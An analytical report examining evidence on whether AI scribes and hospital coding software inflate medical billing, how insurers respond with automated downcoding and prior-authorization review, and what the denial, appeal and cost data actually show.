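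Those extra visits can't account for most of the gain. By the paper's figures, a level 3 visit is worth 1.30 work units and a level 5 visit 2.80, so even three extra visits at each of those levels per physician every month would add only 12.3 of the 35 units. The rest may come from procedures, or from visits that moved from level 4 to level 5, which a combined count of the two levels would miss. A shift from level 4 to level 5 would be a coding effect, and it would be useful to know how large it is.

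Aslim and colleagues write that the shift to complex visits reflects care the physicians delivered "rather than an increase in coding intensity". They argue for this in the main text but don't test it there. They reason that a scribe captures the visit more completely, so doctors can now bill for complexity they used to leave out, and that doctors with time to spare may take on harder cases. Both explanations are plausible, but a fuller note that supports a higher code raises coding intensity in the ordinary sense, even if the note is accurate. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support, and much of their data comes from its platform.

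The UCSF figure comes to about 8 RVUs a month, far below the 35 here. The true gap is wider because UCSF counted all RVUs, not only those for the doctor's work. UCSF looked only at outpatient visits, which may explain part of the gap. Current evidence is good enough to conclude that scribes raise billing somewhat, but not to say by what percentage.

Trilliant Health followed six large health systems that had publicly announced adopting AI scribes and measured the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

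| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

These increases are large, but they are weak evidence about AI's effect. Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and the systems it studied had no generative scribe for most of the six years. For returning patients, the rise was between 1.2 and 2.0 points a year. In doctors' offices generally, the share of visits coded at level 4 alone was rising by 1.3 points a year.

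The billing rules also changed in the middle of the period. Since 2021, the level of a visit has depended on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or on total time, rather than on how thoroughly the doctor documents the history and examination. Trilliant's comparison of 2021 with 2024 mostly avoids that problem because both years fall under the new rules. It found that high-level billing for returning patients rose in every diagnostic category, by 9.5 points for mental and behavioral disorders but by only about 2 points for skin and ear diseases. An AI scribe might cause this difference, since a psychiatric visit is mostly conversation and a skin visit often isn't. But practices that were still learning to use the 2021 rules might produce a similar pattern.

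### Hospital stays

Wennberg and colleagues wrote their study for Blue Health Intelligence, the analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, so it comes from the insurers' side. They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. They kept only the diagnosis-related groups that come in tiers, and counted a stay as complex if it fell in a tier with a complication or major complication.

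The complex share rose by 13.1 points, from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most (the published figures are rounded). In the other hospitals it rose by 4.2 points, from 51.2 to 55.4 percent.

Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees a fast-growing group, even if the growth is due to chance. A hospital could enter the study with 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. With so few patients, the complex share can easily move ten points between two quarters by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because it would tend to produce a low first quarter, a high last quarter and little trend in between, whereas the share in the fast-growing group rose in every quarter but one.

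The timing is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. The study treats 2022 and 2023 as the period before significant AI adoption, but by the last quarter of 2023 the complex share in the fast-growing hospitals had already risen 7.4 points, or about 1.2 points a quarter. Over the next five quarters it rose by 1.1 points a quarter. The rise began too early for generative AI to be the obvious cause, and it didn't speed up when AI spread. Older chart-searching software, new coding staff or a consultant could each have caused it. In the other 90% of hospitals, the average complex share rose by only half a point between 2023 and 2024.

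Wennberg and colleagues did not measure AI use at any hospital. They cite surveys and press releases to show that the rise coincided with AI adoption. Some hospitals in the fast-growing tenth may have had no AI coding tools, and many of the others may have had them. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) likewise treats the link between AI and higher costs as suggestive, not definitive.

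#### The anemia code

The most persuasive part of the study concerns anemia from blood loss after childbirth. The study again divided hospitals by outcome, this time by whether the share of maternity stays with this code had grown by more than about 30 percent.

| | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
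| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Hospitals were classed as fast-growing because their use of the code rose quickly, so that rise is built into the comparison. Transfusion rates are more informative because they were not used to sort the hospitals. If mothers had really started bleeding more, transfusions should have risen along with diagnoses. Transfusions did rise a little, but the fast-growing hospitals recorded about 20 extra diagnoses for each extra transfusion.

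These hospitals also initially recorded anemia about half as often as the others, which is consistent with under-documentation. Catching up would account for roughly half of the 8.3-point rise. The other half is harder to explain as better documentation, because by early 2025 these hospitals coded anemia about 1.5 times as often as the others but gave transfusions to nearly the same share of mothers.

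A flat transfusion rate also doesn't rule out that doctors used to treat milder anemia without recording it, because most anemic mothers never need a transfusion. They may get iron or a repeat blood test instead. The coding rules for secondary diagnoses count clinical evaluation as well as treatment, so a hospital can properly record anemia that a doctor evaluated but did not treat.

One Blue Cross plan audited maternity charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country, where use of the anemia code rose from 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan's reviewers, including its own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases they examined met established clinical criteria for anemia.

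This is the best evidence of inflated coding in the dispute, though it comes from one extreme system, which the insurer chose and audited itself. The study does not report how many charts the reviewers read or which criteria they applied, which matters because hemoglobin commonly falls after a normal delivery. Even on the insurer's figures, some of the added codes may have corrected old omissions. If a bit under 20 percent of the codes were valid, up to 4.7 percent of mothers had real anemia on their record, compared with at most 2.9 percent two years earlier. But for each such correction, the system would have added about ten codes that failed the audit.

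It is also possible that no AI was involved. Many hospitals employ documentation specialists who look for missing diagnoses, but not all of their departments review maternity cases, as ICD10monitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out. Those that do often record this anemia, especially after cesarean sections. A hospital that extended such reviews to its maternity ward could therefore see a sudden jump.

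#### How insurers arrive at the cost

To estimate the cost of coding intensity, Wennberg and colleagues calculated what the 2024–2025 stays would have cost if the share of complex stays had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. For example, if an ordinary stay costs $15,000 and a complex one costs $20,000, 100 stays cost $1.75 million when 50 are complex and $1.775 million when 55 are. The extra $25,000 counts as the result of coding even if five more patients had serious complications, because the calculation doesn't include patients' health.

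By this method, coding accounted for about 20 percent of the 9 percent increase in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or nearly 2 percentage points. The maternity anemia code alone cost the plans an estimated $22 million over the three years.

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's public claims went further than the study. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* says that about $663 million of hospital spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding". News coverage then dropped the "may". HFMA (2026), the association of hospital finance managers, summarized the research as saying that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

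The association's second estimate, released in September 2026, was that more intense billing for hospital stays added $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses made up $653 million of it. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not.

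Using 2023 as the baseline assumes that coding intensity would not have changed without AI. If the complex share had already been rising by one point a year, a comparison with 2023 would count one point in 2024 and two points in 2025 as new, even though that increase would have happened anyway. The $942 million is therefore closer to a ceiling on AI's contribution than to a best estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, acknowledged to CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". The association's plans cover more than 100 million people, so even the full amount is less than $5 per member per year.

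The hospital evidence and the clinic evidence also concern different products. The two studies with proper comparison groups looked at scribes, mostly in ordinary appointments. The insurers are mainly worried about software that searches a hospital chart for billable diagnoses. That software is more likely than scribes to inflate codes, for the reasons in the last section, so a small effect in clinics is weak evidence about hospitals.

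### What vendors promise

Vendors of such software openly advertise extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples from press releases and case studies.

| Vendor and product | Customer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| SmarterDx, chart review | University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences | $5.3 million a year in new revenue |
| SmarterDx, chart review | McLaren Health Care | $11.3 million a year |
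| Arintra, automatic coding | Mercyhealth | 5.1% more revenue |
| Ambience, scribe | John Muir Health | 4% higher coding complexity |
| Ambience, scribe | Hospital customers | $13,000 a year per clinician |

SmarterDx also advertises a return of five dollars for each dollar spent, starting on the first day and without changes to how staff work. When Northwestern Medicine announced its scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, it also mentioned better financial outcomes.

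These figures warrant strong skepticism. Vendors choose which customers to feature in case studies, and they won't feature a hospital whose revenue stayed flat. Ambience's $13,000 is more than four times what Holmgren and colleagues found at UCSF using a comparison group. The insurers' researchers also had a strong incentive to collect the most striking examples.

Still, the advertising shows what vendors think hospitals want to buy. If a chart-review product brings in $11.3 million a year from the same patients, it does so by adding or changing codes, whether or not those codes are right. *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) describes a report by the consultancy PwC that also found that hospitals are using AI to bill more per visit.

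### Sicker patients, better records or inflated bills?

Few in the industry dispute that coding intensity has risen. Axios reports that both insurers and providers in the Peterson institute's working group agreed on this and thought the rise was especially strong in 2025. The providers' agreement is stronger evidence because it doesn't help their case. The institute cautioned that good data for 2025 were still missing.

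Hospitals and insurers disagree about the reason. The American Hospital Association (2026), which represents hospitals, calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" and says that patients are older and have more chronic disease. It attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to treating sicker and more complex patients. It also cites the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are.

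The case-mix index can't show whether patients are sicker, because it is the average weight of a hospital's diagnosis-related groups, and those weights depend on the codes the hospital bills. If software adds a complication to every tenth chart, the index rises even though no patient is sicker. Aging is a poor explanation for the maternity figures, because the age of new mothers hardly changes in three years and would not change only in the hospitals where anemia coding tripled.

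Better documentation is a stronger explanation because it doesn't require patients to be sicker. HFMA quotes an expert from the provider side who takes this view of the Blue Cross findings. Trilliant also thinks better documentation is the more likely cause. It argues that coding software follows rules, and that fraud on this scale would require vendors or physicians at unrelated health systems to conspire. Vendors go further and, in LaPointe's account, blame the billing system rather than AI.

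The argument that hospitals are conspiring is weak, because unrelated hospitals face the same payment tiers and buy from the same few vendors, so their coding can shift in the same direction without coordination. Much of the disputed coding also isn't fraud. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University with no obvious stake in the outcome, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and that coders had previously missed them. Others, he said, "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment. The rules may let a hospital bill for a trivial condition even when its software follows them perfectly.

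Trilliant's better point is that a scribe records the visit, so an insurer that suspects a bill is inflated could in principle compare it with what the doctor and patient said. But the recording may be gone by then. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, Abridge keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days. The insurer BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee complains that once a provider deletes the audio, nobody can easily check whether a diagnosis was appropriate.

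The same insurer says that hospitals are billing for more sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although many of these patients did not get the expected treatment and often had shorter stays. That looks like the anemia pattern, but a short stay can also be a sign of good care, because doctors who recognize sepsis earlier may send patients home sooner.

Razia Hashmi, a physician and vice president at the Blue Cross association, answered the documentation argument for the insurers by asking why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would suddenly diverge. "There may be an element of correct coding there," she said in Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, but she thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely. The divergence makes a general decline in health an implausible explanation. But better documentation could also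 explain it, since one hospital has to fix its records first. The insurers' stronger reply is that hospitals with fast-growing coding intensity ended up well above the others.

For the anemia code, sicker patients are the least likely explanation, and both catching up and overshooting probably contributed. The audit suggests overshooting was the larger factor in at least one system. For office visits, the evidence does not favor either side. An unjustified diagnosis can also harm the patient, because it may stay in the medical record and mislead the next doctor. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI to health care administrators, raised this worry with CNBC and opposes fully autonomous coding.

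### How a study could tell accuracy from inflation

Billing data can't show which of the two explanations is correct, even in principle. Suppose a hospital's coders record anemia in 40 of 1,000 deliveries. The hospital then installs software that suggests diagnoses, and the number rises to 70. The table gives two invented versions of what happened.

| Mothers | Number | Coded before | Coded after, if the software corrects omissions | Coded after, if it inflates |
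|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall in hemoglobin, needed treatment | 60 | 30 | 58 | 35 |
| Small fall, needed nothing | 200 | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| No fall | 740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 70 | 70 |

The insurer receives 70 claims either way. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by grouping the mothers by a measurement the software can't influence, such as the laboratory's hemoglobin values. Hospitals already have those values, and the same method could be used for other diagnoses that depend on a blood test, such as excess acid after bowel surgery.

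To attribute the change to AI, the researcher would also need to know which wards used which tool and when. Ideally, a hospital group would introduce the software ward by ward in random order. The wards still waiting would show how much coding intensity would have risen without the software, which a comparison with 2023 can't show. Scribes and diagnosis-suggesting software should have separate trials, since a combined result could obscure a large effect from one if the other had only a small effect.

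Some diagnoses depend on judgment rather than a laboratory value, so doctors would have to read the charts. These doctors should not work for either side or know which patients the software was used for. They should also read charts where the diagnosis wasn't coded, because an audit of coded charts alone, like the Blue Cross plan's, can find inflated codes but not omitted ones, so it can't test the hospitals' main argument. Where the two sides define a condition differently, the reviewers could report the results under both definitions to show how much of the dispute is about the definition.

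Office visits are harder to check because no lab test measures how complicated a decision was. One option is to keep a random sample of recordings for longer than 30 days and have independent coders assign a level from the audio. Researchers could also send trained actors with a scripted complaint to clinics with and without scribes. Because every visit would present the same problem, sicker patients could not explain a higher average code in the clinics with scribes.

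None of this would be unusually hard to organize. Afshar and colleagues, whose work Aslim and colleagues cite, published a randomized trial of ambient AI in 2025 that focused on practitioners' well-being. A similar trial could also track billing codes and laboratory values.

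## Do insurers answer with AI of their own, and do providers answer back?

Insurers have responded to rising bills with automated payment cuts, and some hospitals have adopted AI because insurers were denying more of their claims. This is evidence that each side responds to the other, although much of it is what companies say about themselves. There is no study of a full round, in which one hospital's coding leads an insurer to tighten its review and the hospital then changes its notes or appeals in response.

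The table lists the main steps in the dispute over billing.

| Date | Step | What links it to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| July–October 2025 | Three large insurers complain about hospitals' billing | Explicit, but addressed to investors |
| October 2025 | Cigna begins automatic downcoding | Each cut depends on how the doctor bills |
| November 2025 | Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts starts reviewing doctors with unusually high codes | Same |
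| During 2025 | Rush, a Chicago hospital system, builds a bot | One insurer's denials and record requests had jumped |
| March 2026 | Maryland orders Cigna to stop | None; a regulator intervened |
| By May 2026 | Aetna extends downcoding from 12 states to nearly all | High visit codes, with no stated link to AI |
| July 2026 | A software firm advertises AI against downcoding | Explicit, but it is marketing |

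### Insurers complain about coding, then cut payments

In July 2025, Gail Boudreaux, chief executive of the insurer Elevance, told investors that some providers were using "more aggressive coding tactics", according to *The ‘AI arms race’ reshaping healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. In September, Centene's chief executive said that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", as Roy and S K report. On a third-quarter earnings call, UnitedHealthcare's Tim Noel blamed part of the company's costs on health systems billing for more services per visit, according to *Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers* in Becker's Payer Issues.

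These executives had to explain high costs, which gave them a reason to blame hospitals. Noel also mentioned more specialists visiting each hospital patient and more care in expensive settings, neither of which coding software would obviously cause.

Cigna was planning its cuts before most of these complaints. The president of the Texas Medical Association had objected in writing by July 30, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements*. Under the policy, Cigna lowers level 4 and 5 codes if it believes a physician consistently bills them for visits whose main diagnosis and other claim details don't indicate that level, according to Cantrell's *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (2025). Cigna says this leaves nearly 99 percent of its in-network providers unaffected, and 97 percent of those who bill levels 4 and 5, according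 to Becker's Payer Issues' *How 3 insurers are trying to tighten E/M billing oversight*.

These terms are better evidence of a response than any earnings call, because whether Cigna cuts a payment depends on how that doctor bills. But Cigna is reacting to high codes, whether or not a scribe produced them. A specialist who has billed level 5 for twenty years without a scribe could lose money, while a clinic whose new scribe raises its share of level 4 visits from low to average probably would not.

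Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reviews clinicians whose billing stands out from their peers'. Anthem Blue Cross of California proposed comparing billing among doctors whose patients have similar risk scores. Peer comparison works less well when everyone's codes are rising. Suppose the average practice bills 40 percent of visits at level 4 or 5, and an insurer flags any practice 20 percentage points above average. If scribes lift the average to 50 percent, a practice can go from 55 to 65 percent without being flagged. Scribes that list more diagnoses also make patients look sicker, which raises the billing level expected in a risk-adjusted comparison.

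The American Academy of Sleep Medicine, a professional society, counted 11 more health plans with active or proposed downcoding programs after Cigna and Aetna began theirs.

The most direct link to providers' AI comes from PHTI's January 2026 workshop, where people from health plans said coding intensity rose as soon as providers switched on AI tools. PHTI describes insurers' downcoding as a response to that rise. The participants spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check which insurers saw this or how they measured it. Insurers will "deploy more AI" against aggressive hospital coding, according to the headline of an October 2025 STAT News article that PHTI also cites.

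Insurers can also respond without AI. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan planned to halve its payment for some office visits from May 2026 if the patient had a minor procedure the same day. The cut would also affect doctors who never inflated a code. Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina announced a similar policy in 2024 and withdrew it in less than two months, so the dispute over these payments began before most hospitals had AI scribes.

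Doctors fought the new policies mainly through their associations and state regulators. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that after protests in California, Cigna dropped its policy for one type of plan there and paused it for another. Anthem postponed its California program until June 2026 while the state reviewed it. Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ruled that it must formally dispute a claim and request documents instead of changing the code itself. Indiana has since banned downcoding by AI alone, according to AASM.

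These interventions have slowed escalation in some states, but Aetna continued to expand its program. The interventions also don't cover Cigna's work for employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal regulators, not the states, oversee that work.

### Hospitals answer denials

HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded American hospital chain, uses AI tools that its finance chief, Michael Marks, described as a response "to the growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers", Roy and S K report.

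Rush University System for Health is the most complete example. One insurer began asking for more medical records and denying more care as medically unnecessary, so Rush built a bot to handle those cases, according to HFMA's *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026). Rush says these denials have since fallen, and that some of the insurer's requests are down 25 percent.

So far this is a move and a counter-move, but the insurer did not then increase its requests, as it would have in an arms race. Rush's claims may now include the evidence the insurer wanted, or the insurer may have turned to hospitals that resist less. Rush also evaluated its own project, without a comparison group.

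HFMA also found signs that insurers now contest smaller claims. Sheila Augustine, who runs patient billing at Nebraska Medicine, remembers insurers reviewing claims of around $100,000 and says the amount is now "a lot lower". The contest model predicts this when disputes cost less to open. One manager's memory is weak evidence, but claims data could easily confirm it.

Appeals are getting faster to write too. A partner at the consultancy Guidehouse, which builds AI agents for this work, says a nurse practitioner can review up to 50 medical-necessity denials in a good week, while an agent can review about 3,500. The gain at Nebraska Medicine has been much smaller so far. AI has cut the time staff spend on an appeal letter from 15 minutes to between 8 and 10, and the share of appeals that succeed has risen from 68–70 percent to perhaps 71–72 percent. Kaiser Permanente reports that AI-written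 appeals recover about 15 percent more. As long as a person checks each letter, hospitals won't get close to the seventyfold increase in output that the Guidehouse figures imply.

Vendors now sell AI as a defense against insurers. Ware (2026), an executive at the software firm ModMed, promises in the sponsored article *Flipping the script on payer denials and downcoding* to explain how practices can "finally fight back with AI".

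Downcoding could also increase coding intensity, even though it is meant to restrain it. Cigna's test relies on details in the claim, so a better clinical note helps mainly when the doctor appeals a cut. Listing more diagnoses on the claim might prevent the cut altogether, and doctors who learn this would have a reason to list more. There is no evidence yet that they have learned it, but researchers could check whether claims from the affected doctors have started to list more conditions.

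Each side says the other started it. Cleveland Clinic's finance chief says providers are "chasing this a bit", and Aron Klein of Carle Health in Illinois says insurers are "definitely ahead". Insurers say hospitals' coding forced them to act. Both sides may be sincere, but a company that would have bought AI anyway to save labor also has reason to call the purchase self-defense, so these statements can't show that either side would have spent less if the other had used less AI.

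### Prior authorization and the "bot wars"

Several participants in PHTI's workshop reported "bot wars" over prior authorization, meaning automated exchanges that multiply the messages about each request. For example, a hospital's software might submit a request for a scan, and the insurer's software respond by requesting records of earlier treatment. The hospital's software sends them within seconds, and the insurer's then requests something else. When a nurse had to answer each message, both sides had a reason to keep the exchange short.

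"Bots don't get tired of asking questions," one provider told the workshop, adding that the queue for review kept growing. In that account, a person still has to work through the queue. Questions that take one side little effort to ask can therefore create a lot of work for the other, even if only one side has automated.

Bots may more commonly face a manual process than another bot. PHTI reports that only 40 percent of prior authorization transactions are automated and that most still involve phone calls, faxes or other manual steps. PHTI also didn't count messages per request, so its report establishes that people in the industry have seen exchanges between bots, but not how common they are.

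In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article on insurers' use of AI, Mello and colleagues say they think AI could speed up the approval of clear cases and help providers send complete requests, but they worry that it will also make wrongful denials cheaper. They also report that no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI, so nobody can say how much AI has contributed to rising denial rates, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

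Insurers could fill part of that gap by disclosing how long human reviewers spend on the files they deny. They have not done so, and Becker's Payer Issues reports that researchers want to know. Average decision times can't show this, because they would fall both if software approved easy cases instantly and if reviewers rushed to deny hard ones.

Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so hospitals often respond to denials and record requests without knowing whether a model or a person produced them.

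Mello and colleagues also describe how AI could lead one side to give up. Some tools predict which appeals will succeed, partly from the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has always rejected appeals over a certain back operation, for example, a hospital's software could predict that new appeals will fail and recommend dropping them, even if the patients qualify. The insurer would then benefit from its refusals and have a reason to continue them.

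### Medicare's trial of AI review

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) trial gives a clearer view of how providers react, because it introduced AI review on a fixed date in some states but not others. It began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, but in these states it now requires it for services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. A private technology company in each state reviews the requests. Medicare chose services it considers prone to waste, so WISeR is not a response to providers' AI.

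When a contractor refuses a request and Medicare doesn't pay for the service, the contractor receives a share of the service's average regional cost, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS reduces that share if the contractor is slow or inaccurate, and withholds it if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. A clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the contractor pays for each new review but can collect only once per patient and service.

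To see how far these safeguards go, suppose the contractor's share is $200 and each resubmission costs it $30. If half of the doctors it refuses resubmit and win, a refusal still earns an average of

0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $30 = $85.

An insurer loses money by refusing valid requests only if more than 87 percent of doctors resubmit and win. Audits and quality penalties would lower that threshold. If providers used AI to resubmit every valid request automatically, insurers would no longer profit from wrongful refusals.

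Medicare has tried a similar arrangement before, paying auditors a share of what they recovered, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under WISeR, a provider can appeal only after delivering the care and submitting a claim, so a clinic that wants to appeal risks not being paid for the treatment. Resubmission is probably the only practical way for most doctors to object.

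The first months went badly. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports widespread delays and denials, based on about 1,000 pages of government records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that published the report, sued to get the records and is hardly neutral. But CMS's own letters support much of the account. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that between January and March, the agency confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) also describes miscommunication and frustrated providers.

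Doctors seem to have responded mostly by providing fewer of the targeted services. An October 2026 study by Neprash and Barnett, summarized in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), compared the WISeR states with other states over the first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and other targeted services by about 20 percent. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

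Use of other services did not change significantly, which suggests that doctors didn't make up the lost income by performing more of them. This fits the case in contest theory where the weaker side gives up, but the period was short. Some procedures may only have been waiting in a contractor's backlog, and practices may need more than six months to buy software and learn which requests succeed. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization itself, since any approval requirement would discourage some requests.

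### Have denials and appeals changed?

KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy, reported that 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 were appealed and 82 percent of those were overturned. These figures are widely quoted. The table adds 2024 data from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and 2025 data from its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

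| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (six large insurers, non-urgent requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per member | 1.8 | 1.7 | Not available |
| Requests denied | 6.4% | 7.7% | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% | Not available |
| Appeals that overturned the denial | 82% | 81% | 67% |

Little had changed by 2024. The denial rate was 7.7 percent, close to the 7.4 percent of 2022, and the number of requests per member was the same as in 2019. If bots had been sending insurers many more requests, that number should have risen. But it is a count of decisions, so a request that took twelve messages to settle instead of two would still count once.

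The share of denials that were appealed grew from 7.5 percent in 2019 but had stopped growing by 2024. KFF's figures imply that the number of appeals rose by about a quarter, from roughly 370,000 in 2023 to 470,000 in 2024. It rose because insurers denied more requests, not because providers became more likely to appeal.

Much of the sharp change in the 2025 column may come from a new method. For 2025, KFF weighted insurers by their number of members, while earlier figures counted every request equally. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of about 1.0 requests per member, and Elevance denied 4.2 percent of about 3.0 requests per member. If the two had equal membership, pooling their requests would give a denial rate of 6.4 percent, while weighting them by membership would give 8.5 percent, a third higher for the same decisions.

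Following one company avoids some of that problem. UnitedHealth's denial rate went from 12.8 percent of all requests in 2024 to 17 percent of non-urgent requests in 2025. That could be a real increase, but UnitedHealth had also reduced the number of services that need approval and exempted some doctors with good records. If an insurer stops requiring approval for services it almost always approves, its denial rate rises even if it denies no additional care. The drop in the success rate of appeals from 81 to 67 percent has similar problems, because the 67 percent figure excludes urgent requests and again weights insurers by membership.

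The first comparable national data for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace cover 2025. Large insurers denied 14 percent of non-urgent requests in Medicaid and 18 percent in the marketplace. Appeals overturned 47 percent of the denials they challenged in Medicaid and 43 percent in the marketplace.

Hospitals' own claims data also show a small increase in denials. The share of claims that insurers initially denied rose from 11.41 percent in 2024 to 11.65 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Kodiak Solutions figures in HFMA's article. Some health systems report larger increases. At CommonSpirit Health, denials rose 7 percent in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, according to The Hertel Report.

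Disputes that reach independent reviewers outside the insurer follow a different pattern. In four states, these cases rose 65 percent, from 7,685 in 2019 to 12,685 in 2023, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. Healthcare Dive reports that reviewers in New York overturned 38 percent of the denials they examined in 2019 and almost 53 percent in 2025. New York supplied most of the cases in the four-state study, so the two findings overlap.

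Much of this growth came before AI appeal tools were common. A surge in weak, automatically written appeals is also an unlikely explanation, because those should lose more often, and the success rate rose. Either insurers' denials had become harder to defend or the appeals had improved. The New York researchers didn't study which of these happened.

Stable denial rates, such as the one among scribe users at UCSF, look like the best evidence against a loop, but they can miss downcoding. Brad Tinnermon, a finance executive at Kaiser Permanente, told HFMA that his team probably sees more reduced payments than denials, and that the reductions often don't trigger denial-tracking software.

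The share of denials appealed stayed flat, which is stronger evidence against escalation, at least through 2024, because easier appeals should have raised it. The downcoding programs and most of the appeal tools came later. Researchers would need counts of appeals, record requests and lowered codes for the same hospitals and insurers over time to test for an escalation loop since then. Public reports on prior authorization contain none of these counts.

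## How much of the cost is waste, and who bears it?

Most of the money at stake in the billing dispute is a transfer, not waste. No study has shown that AI has, on balance, increased or reduced the waste.

The Blue Cross association estimated $942 million in extra hospital payments. If the care didn't change, almost all of that money is a transfer. It may be unfair to the people who pay premiums, but it can't simply be added to the cost of paperwork.

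| Cost | Transfer or loss? | Has anyone measured AI's effect on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher billing code for the same care | Transfer | Roughly, for scribes; not for hospital coding software |
| Refused or reduced payment for care already given | Transfer | No |
| Staff time on requests, claims and appeals | Loss | Only within single organizations |
| Repeated submissions of one request | Loss | No |
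| AI licences | Some of each | Spending, roughly; not the resources used |
| Delayed or abandoned care | Loss, if the care was worth its cost | Not separately from the effect of requiring approval |
| Coverage that people drop when premiums rise | Mostly loss | No |

Part of a licence fee covers the vendor's resource costs, and the rest is profit, which is a transfer to the vendor. If a clinic pays $3,000 for an AI scribe and the vendor spends $1,000 on computing, engineers and support, the other $2,000 is a transfer.

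National totals for administrative waste are a poor guide to the cost of disputes. PHTI cites an estimate of $350 billion a year from research published in 2019. Up to $84 billion of that is fraud and abuse, much of which is a transfer. The other $266 billion covers administrative complexity in general, including work that involves no dispute. In *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, a prize-winning student essay, Rediger (2026) expects AI to reduce waste and cites $600 billion to $1 trillion for all administrative spending, up to half of which may be excess. Rediger also reports that hospitals' financial filings mislabel nearly half of administrative spending, which makes the totals themselves unreliable.

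### The cost of one request

The cost of prior authorization is easier to estimate. Each submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. PHTI took these figures from *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), which took them from earlier work.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of each cycle by 60 percent, but a request that used to take one cycle now takes three.

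| | Cost per cycle | Cycles | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60–80 | 1 | $60–80 |
| With AI | $24–32 | 3 | $72–96 |

The total cost rises by a fifth. In general, if AI saves a share s of the cost of each cycle and multiplies the number of cycles by n, it multiplies the total by (1 − s) × n. With a 60 percent saving, the total would break even at 2.5 cycles and fall by a fifth at two.

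Only the starting cost in this example comes from published estimates. Nobody has measured a 60 percent saving across both sides or a tripling of cycles, and the reports of "bot wars" included no counts. In Sahni and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of provider staff and 79 percent of insurer staff said that prior authorization volumes had grown over the previous three years. But the survey took place in spring 2023, which is too early to blame generative AI for the growth.

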